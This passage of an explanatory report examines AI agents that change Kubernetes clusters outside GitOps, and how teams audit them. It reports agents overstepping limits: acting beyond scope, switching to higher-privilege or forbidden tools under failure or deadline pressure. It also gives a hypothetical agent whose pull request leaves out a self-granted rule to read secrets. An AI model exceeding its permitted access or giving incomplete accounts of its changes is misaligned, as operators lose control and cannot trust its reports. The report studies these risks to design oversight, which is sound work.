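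The 100% is less impressive than it looks, because a program that copies everything except one value can't damage the rest of the file. Also, about 80 of the 83 tasks came from a single file. In a separate test with deliberately difficult targets, the program refused whenever it should have, except when a value was a YAML *alias* (a reference to text elsewhere in the file), in which case it edited the wrong line. Davineni built the program he tested, but he reports this failure and has published the benchmark.

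For the payments service, the program's more serious limits are in finding the right place to edit. It changes only single existing values and refuses to edit Helm templates. With Kustomize, it prefers the environment's overlay if the deployment appears in several places. If the deployment appears only in the shared base, the program has one match and would presumably write a correctly formatted one-line patch there, which is the wrong file because it changes all three environments. Combining Davineni's edit with GitOps Reverser's before-and-after comparison would catch this mistake, provided the comparison covered every environment.

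### Whether a safer edit reduces the need for direct access

Even if agents could edit Git quickly and reliably, teams might still have reason to let them change the cluster directly, because faster drafting saves little time. In the earlier illustration, drafting takes one of the 20 minutes on the slow Git route. Cutting that to 0.2 minutes leaves 19.2, so a direct change still saves 17 minutes, worth $17,000, against an expected cost of $13,000. The Git route would be the better choice only if the checks and review shrank from 14 minutes to below 10.

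A safer edit could help with that indirectly. A reviewer who knows that a program changed one value and copied the rest has less to read, and the team could justify fewer checks for such patches. It might even merge a few kinds automatically, such as those that raise the number of copies in production to no more than ten. Davineni's program deliberately does not merge patches, and his experiment didn't measure review times, so this remains a possibility.

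But the same tools also make direct changes cheaper. The team is less likely to forget a back-port if an agent has a correct one ready by morning. If that lowers q from 10% to 2%, the expected cost of bypassing Git falls from $13,000 to $10,600, which would give a team with a slow review process a slightly better case for direct access.

### Checks that catch a plausible but wrong patch

A patch can be well formed and change the right file but still fail to do what its description claims. In an example from *IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to fix a server configuration with unencrypted disks, but it turned off the server's public internet address instead and left the disks unencrypted. A hurried reviewer might well accept this edit because it looks like a security improvement.

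Chauhan asked three models to repair 70 faulty Terraform and Kubernetes files. All the repaired files had valid syntax, but only 32–50% of the repairs removed the fault on a single try without adding a new one, according to Checkov, a program that scans such files for security problems. When the models could see the scan results and try up to twice more, the range rose to 68–92%. Checkov supplied both the feedback and the final score, so the second range partly measures how well the models learned to pass its checks. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) also pairs a model with a rule-based program, which corrects files before and after the model edits them.

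Both experiments start from a fault that a scanner can recognise, but a back-port does not, because neither 3 nor 10 copies is a fault in itself. The nearest equivalent to a scanner is comparing the repository with the live cluster.

That comparison depends on reading the cluster correctly. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with a log-reading tool that silently returned nothing. The agent's success at locating faults fell from 22.2% to 11.1%. The paper's own system, which must check each property in two different ways before reaching a conclusion, scored 20% with the same broken tool. The benchmark tests fault diagnosis, not repairs to Git, but an agent writing a back-port could make the same error. If its query for new objects times out and returns nothing, it may conclude that nobody created any.

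Automation can also help triage drift after a run of incidents. *Demo* (Bhagvanthakur, 2026) describes tfdrift, a tool that sorts Terraform drift into four severity levels. In a test on more than 150 workspaces, filtering by severity removed 73% of alerts and kept 94% of the security-relevant changes. Because it dropped the other 6%, such a filter is better used to decide which changes people review first than to exclude changes from review.

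None of these experiments tests the complete GitOps task, in which an agent changes a cluster during an outage and someone later has to decide which changes to keep, find the corresponding source in Git and write the patch.

### When the agent that made the change also writes the patch

Having the operations agent write its own back-port is convenient because it already has the details, but the usual check then loses much of its value. The check compares Git with the cluster, and the agent has written both. If the agent wrongly blamed the payments backlog on too few copies of the service, it scales the service to ten copies, writes ten into production's file and explains that the service needed more capacity. The reviewer then sees a cluster, a file and an explanation that agree because they all come from the same mistaken diagnosis.

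The agent's account can also be incomplete without any part of it being false. Suppose that the pull request raises production to ten copies and says that this resolved the backlog. The API server's audit log might show four changes by the agent's account that night:

- 3:04: turned off automated sync for the payments application
- 3:05: scaled production from 3 copies to 6
- 3:08: scaled it from 6 to 10
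- 3:10: created a rule that lets the agent's account read passwords and keys.

The pull request covers only the change to ten copies. The new access rule, like Kubernaut's new Secret, probably wouldn't show as drift, so whoever owns the back-port needs the log to know that the rule exists and that sync is still off. A summary of lasting changes would also omit the step from 3 to 6 copies, but a reviewer needs to see it because it shows that the first attempt didn't work, which might mean the number of copies was never the problem.

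An independent log therefore gives reviewers a list of changes that doesn't rely on the agent to report them completely and accurately. A second program, with no access to the agent's notes, can mark each logged change as kept in Git, reversed or unexplained. In Kubernetes, ordinary code is enough for this and would avoid adding another model's errors. The team could then block the merge, or at least keep the incident open, until no unexplained changes remain.

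This works only if the log is complete enough. Kubernetes administrators choose how much detail to record. At the lowest useful setting, the log shows that the agent's account patched the deployment, but not that the number of replicas went from 3 to 10. If someone opens a shell inside a container, the log records the request but not what they type afterwards. The agent also needs its own account and must not be able to edit or switch off the log.

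According to its documentation, GitOps Reverser can record less than a team expects. It learns about changes by watching the API. If it loses the connection, it later commits only the final state, so the steps from 3 copies to 6 and then 10 could appear as one change from 3 to 10. By default, every commit carries the same configured name. To name the account behind each change, the tool needs a live feed of the API server's audit events, which ConfigButler says the managed Kubernetes services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft generally don't provide. When the feed is on but has no matching event, the tool marks the author as unknown instead of using the default name, so the reviewer can see which commits to look into.

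Reviewers can't tell from the log alone why the agent acted, even if the log is complete. The reason the agent gave when it requested access is better evidence than the explanation in the pull request, because the agent wrote it before the repair had succeeded or failed. Reviewers can compare the two accounts with each other and with the service's measurements. If the backlog was already shrinking at 3:02, before the agent changed anything, production probably doesn't need ten copies, even if the patch is well written.

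## Studies, surveys and logs on how often limits are overstepped

An emergency exception can work well the first few times and then become a routine way to change production. Agents may use more access than a repair needs, and people may stop reading the requests they approve. The studies below cover how agents behave when instructions are vague or the permitted route fails, how hospital staff used emergency access, and what developers report about their own agents. None of them counts break-glass exceptions under GitOps.

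### Vague instructions

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 69 kinds of operations task, such as restarting a development deployment or rolling back a staging release. Each task had 32 wordings, making 2,208 prompts. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they named its target, and whether the action would affect a contained or a shared system. The tools and the correct action stayed the same. For the payments service, a precise wording would name the `payments` deployment in production, while a vague one might mention only the service that keeps crashing.

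The benchmark counts two kinds of violation. In a *wrong target* violation, the agent changes something other than the intended object. In an *overscope* violation, it does more than the task requires, for example by restarting every service in a namespace to fix one. A single run can include both. A program compares the system's state before and after each run and flags any change that isn't on a list of permitted changes, so the result doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

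The agents ran in three command-line tools (OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex) with confirmation prompts switched off. The last column is the number of violations divided by the number of runs in which the agent changed something.

| Tool and model | Correct, with no violation | At least one violation | Violations among runs with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5** | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% |
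| **OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini** | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% |
| **OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4** | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% |
| **Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5** | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% |
| **Codex, Codex-5.1-mini** | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% |

In most of the remaining runs, the agent asked a question or stopped after making a plan. DeepSeek-v4 had both the most correct runs and the most violations because it acted in 83% of runs, far more often than the other models.

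Naming the object made the biggest difference. Among runs with a change, 67.9% were correct when the instruction identified the object uniquely, compared with only 8.6% for the vaguest references. An emergency request form should therefore require the object's exact name. Even when the instruction named a unique object, agents exceeded the scope in 31.4% of the runs with a change. A role that covers only one deployment, such as payments, would block some of those changes. The possible damage had almost no effect on whether agents acted, with action in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones.

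Overscope violations were most common on live systems. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring, compared with 14.4–37.6% for other work, such as editing repositories. This is consistent with the argument for keeping agents on the Git route, but the tasks differed between categories, so the benchmark doesn't compare the same repair made through Git and through the API. The 77.2% figure is uncertain because it comes from a handful of tasks.

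A team can influence how often an agent asks before acting. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in the Codex tool but only 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex makes asking easier. During an outage, asking delays the response by however long the answer takes, which could be eight minutes if the engineer is asleep.

These rates don't predict how often an agent would overstep in a real company. Many of the instructions were deliberately vague, the Kubernetes commands were simulated, and the test didn't include the strongest current models. Ji and colleagues call the rates a lower bound, but they also say that real teams have approval steps and background knowledge that the test leaves out. Both would tend to reduce violations.

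### When the permitted route keeps failing

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when tools with ordinary permissions fail. In each of 544 simulated scenarios, the agent had six tools that could all do the job, three with ordinary permissions and three with broader ones. Calls to the ordinary tools returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The agent had five turns in which it could retry, switch to another ordinary tool or use a broader one. It overstepped if it used a broader tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

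Six of the 11 models overstepped in more than 30% of scenarios. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%. Infrastructure tasks had some of the highest rates, from 7.1% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 64.3% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

Errors made overstepping much more likely. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35. A GitOps agent could face the same choice if its push to the Git server failed and its shell also had kubectl credentials.

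Some of those 35 cases might be defensible in a real outage. After two connection errors, an engineer could reasonably suspect a common cause and stop trying similar tools, and a break-glass policy might then allow a direct change. The benchmark counts every untried ordinary tool as a working alternative, so its results don't separate justified exceptions from premature ones.

Models overstepped less when they were instructed to prefer the narrowest tool and retry before escalating, but these instructions helped less once the ordinary tools had begun to fail. Training on similar scenarios worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's overall rate of overstepping from 64.9% to 27.0%. General safety training didn't reliably help, and a model that refuses to help an attacker may still use administrator rights to fix a memory limit. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on a test of harmful requests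 rose from 21.6% to 85.8%, but its rate of overstepping also rose, from 50.4% to 60.7%.

### Deadlines and forbidden tools

In each simulation, *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave an agent a safe tool and a forbidden one for the same task, with instructions that explained the harm the forbidden tool would cause. The safe tool always returned an error from the system behind it. If the agent didn't use the forbidden tool, it received up to 12 increasingly urgent messages from increasingly senior senders. In simulations with time pressure, the deadline shrank from more than six months to less than an hour. Others used financial losses, scarce resources or threats to replace the agent.

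Across all models and kinds of pressure, agents used the forbidden tool in 46.9% of simulations. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, at 79.0%. Without pressure, most models had low rates, such as about 2.2% for OpenAI's o3. Time pressure increased use of the forbidden tool, but the 46.9% average includes other kinds of pressure too.

Repetition may also explain part of the increase. The no-pressure score covers one round, while the final score counts any use of the forbidden tool in up to 13 rounds. If pressure had no effect and an agent had a 5% chance of using the tool in each round, it would still have a 49% chance of using it at least once in 13 rounds. Pressure probably matters, because Sehwag and colleagues report that many violations came immediately after it began. But repetition would also be a problem in a long outage, because an agent that keeps retrying a failed merge has many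 chances to try something else.

The tool's name also had a large effect. OpenAI's o4-mini used the forbidden tool in 15.8% of simulations when the tool's name described the harm and in 59.3% when the name sounded harmless, even though the function and warnings were the same. In one example, `force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access` became `enable_direct_log_access_mode`. An agent may therefore use an emergency tool more often if it is called `quick_fix` than if its name mentions bypassing review.

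Like the benchmark's scenarios, a payments outage could involve a failing tool, a short deadline and impatient executives. However, three of the benchmark's four subject areas are biology, chemistry and AI systems that copy themselves. Using the forbidden tool is always wrong in the benchmark, whereas a direct change to production can be the right response to an outage. If the agent gives up, the simulation sends a more urgent message, while a real agent could hand the incident to an engineer. The tested models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

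Both tests strengthen the case for having someone other than the agent issue the emergency credential, so that the agent can't decide by itself that the Git route has failed.

### Emergency access in Norwegian hospitals

People can also come to rely on an exception. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined access logs from a Norwegian hospital whose records system let staff bypass the normal access rules. They found the bypasses "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". They also noted that the log was huge and that the recorded reasons were often standard phrases or uninformative.

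Eight years later, Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Access Control for Electronic Patient Records), surveyed clinical staff and system administrators in several rounds and analysed reports from a hospital trust's database. Staff still used exceptions extensively, and still nobody systematically followed up the long logs. Hystad considers the exceptions necessary for patient safety because the normal rules didn't fit the way staff treated patients.

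Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national audit office, tested 16 departments at four hospital trusts in spring 2014. Staff had to give a reason for emergency access, but the system accepted any word or even a single character. At two of the trusts, the auditors found access rights still open after staff stopped needing them. In three of the four Oslo departments, staff had borrowed one another's logins, so actions could be logged under the wrong person's name.

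The lesson about causes probably applies to GitOps. If a payments team's agent needs the same exception every week, the normal process is probably too slow for that repair. A faster review or a pre-approved change in Git might fix that, but stricter warnings won't. The hospitals' reason field would be an even weaker check on an agent, which can write a detailed, plausible reason for every request.

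The frequency of exceptions in hospitals doesn't carry over to production incidents, because doctors see unexpected patients every day, while serious outages should be less common. The hospital exceptions in these studies also let staff read records, so there was no configuration change to back-port. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) argues that getting information to clinicians takes precedence over privacy in a crisis. Teams can't apply that rule directly to production changes, because a mistaken change can make the outage worse.

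### How often people approve requests

Requiring a second person's approval can keep exceptions rare only if that person sometimes refuses. According to Ji and colleagues, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic uses the figure to argue for a mode that asks less often, because people tire of approving prompts. The prompts come from general coding work, so engineers might be more careful with a request to change production.

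A 93% approval rate doesn't show whether people read the requests. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful reviewer might refuse all 20 and another 50 that were harmless but unclear, and would approve 93%. Someone who refused 70 at random would also approve 93%, but would let through about 19 of the harmful ones on average. To tell the two apart, a team would need to know which requests were harmful.

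The designs covered earlier depend on this approval step. If the engineer in the ten-minute example approves nearly everything, the agent still makes exactly the change she approved, but that change may be bad.

### What developers want and what they allow

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed Microsoft developers in July 2025 for *To Copilot and Beyond*, and 101 gave substantive answers about infrastructure and operations. Of these, 40.6% wanted AI to help gather evidence during incidents or improve alerts. Respondents wanted a person to control write access to production and objected to autonomous rollbacks and security policy changes. One wrote that AI "does not get any permissions to do anything but read and alert". Respondents also warned against rubber-stamp approvals.

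The paper doesn't report how many of the 101 respondents stated each limit, so it doesn't show that all of them opposed production writes. About 15% of the developers who received the survey responded, and those with strong views may have been more likely to do so. Respondents also gave their preferences before many teams had used an operations agent. Less than a year later, Microsoft listed autonomous mode as the default for new response plans in its own Azure SRE Agent.

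In May and June 2026, 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American firms. 1Password sells password management and is building a service that issues credentials to agents, so it benefits if companies worry about agent access. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, 46% of the developers ran agents in production, and 40% gave agents persistent access to systems and secrets. At about four in ten organisations, agents could reach data that nobody had approved for them.

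Persistent access may be read-only, so the 40% figure doesn't mean that 40% of developers let agents change production at any time. The two surveys are compatible because the Microsoft respondents objected mainly to unsupervised changes, while 1Password asked about access of any kind.

In a survey, 33% of developers who use agents said their company had experienced a breach or security incident tied to an overprivileged non-human identity. Non-human identities include ordinary scripts and service accounts, so this figure isn't a rate of incidents caused by AI agents. Respondents also disagreed about who is accountable when an agent causes harm, with 5% naming the agent itself.

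One network administrator described an outage involving an agent with an expired credential. The outage took a long time to trace because audit trails for non-human accounts were "basically nonexistent". Help Net Security says that the agent kept using the credential after it expired, but the administrator's words could also mean that the agent stopped working when the credential expired. Either way, setting an expiry time didn't help the team see what the agent was doing.

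### Numbers a team can track

A team can look for the same problems in its own records.

| Problem | Number to track |
|---|---|
| **Exceptions become routine** | Exceptions per month and per incident |
| **People approve by habit** | Share of deliberately wrong test requests that approvers refuse |
| **Access outlives the task** | Median time from a credential's last use to its expiry |
| **Logs are too thin** | Share of agents' direct changes traceable to an agent and the person who authorised it |
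| **Reviews don't happen** | Share of exceptions reviewed within a week |
| **Direct changes stay out of Git** | Median time to back-port |

The monthly number of exceptions can be misleading on its own. Ten exceptions in a month with 20 incidents may be less worrying than five in a month with five incidents, because in the second case the team bypassed Git twice as often per incident. Recorded exceptions can also fall while direct changes continue, if engineers stop filling in the form. Comparing the exception records with the API server's log would show how many direct changes have no record.

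A team can test approvals by mixing harmless test requests with real ones outside incidents. A test request might be to raise the memory limit of the wrong service, with the system set to discard the change even if someone approves it. If approvers accept eight out of ten such requests, the approval step offers little protection. Very short approval times also suggest that approvers aren't checking the changes, because nobody can check a long patch in two seconds.

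The ten-minute token in the earlier example stays valid for almost ten minutes after the patch. A default four-hour Argo CD grant used only for a two-minute repair would leave 238 minutes of unnecessary access. Standing access has no expiry, so the team should count those accounts separately or they won't show up in the median. It should also track how long reconciliation stays suspended after the service recovers.

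An easy way to test logs is to pick 20 direct changes by agents at random and try to find out which agent made each one, who authorised it and what the old value was. If all 20 can be traced, the test shows only that fewer than about 14% of such changes are untraceable, at 95% confidence. The sample needs to come from the API server's log rather than the agent's own reports.

The median time to back-port should include changes that are still waiting. Suppose a team made six direct changes, back-ported four of them after 2, 3, 5 and 9 hours, and forgot the other two. The median is four hours for the completed changes alone, and seven hours if the forgotten changes are counted as taking longer than nine. Both medians are well within a 24-hour deadline even though a third of the changes never reached Git, so the team should also report how many changes are overdue.

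An agent can quickly use up the time a team has for reviews. If it makes 40 direct changes in a night and each takes ten minutes to review, reviewing them all takes six hours and 40 minutes. A team that can spare one hour a day can review six. The team could limit the agent to six direct changes a day, or allow more only when they repeat a repair that someone has already reviewed.

These records can eventually improve the earlier cost comparison, but some estimates will take much longer than others. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of direct changes cause harm, a team would need 149 in a row without harm. At ten a month, that would take more than a year, during which a new model or a wider role for the agent could make the earlier results less relevant. Forgotten back-ports are easier to measure. If the team forgets to back-port 10% of direct changes, ten changes a month should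 produce about one case a month.
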